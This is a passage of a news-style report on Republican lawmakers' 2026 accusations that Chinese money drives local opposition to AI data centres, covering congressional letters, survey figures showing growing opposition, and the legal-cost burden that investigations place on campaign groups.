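Republicans in Congress quickly took up the charge of foreign influence. In June, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, asked the administration to investigate. Portuondo (2026), in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, found that the reports Guthrie relied on did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns for moratoriums, called Guthrie's claims "disingenuous attacks". Trump said he was "not worried" about Chinese funding.

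Six days after Guthrie's letter, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, cited the Sanders panel in a letter asking the Justice Department for a full investigation (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). In July six House members asked the department to check whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. They cited a Fox News report that a grand jury was already investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups (Representative Gooden's office, 2026).

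The accusations do not seem to have made data centres more popular. A University of Pennsylvania survey found that in August 61% of Americans opposed new ones in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who is himself hawkish on China, warned that it was "not a winning political message" to tell people the Communist Party had paid for their opinions.

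An investigation could still hurt campaigners, because even a group that has done nothing wrong has to pay lawyers to answer it. A nonprofit with $200,000 a year, like the one in Utah, could spend much of its budget on legal fees. The House members' request is also broad enough to cover companies. Nvidia, for example, lobbies on export controls and shares Xue's view that the current ones are a mistake.
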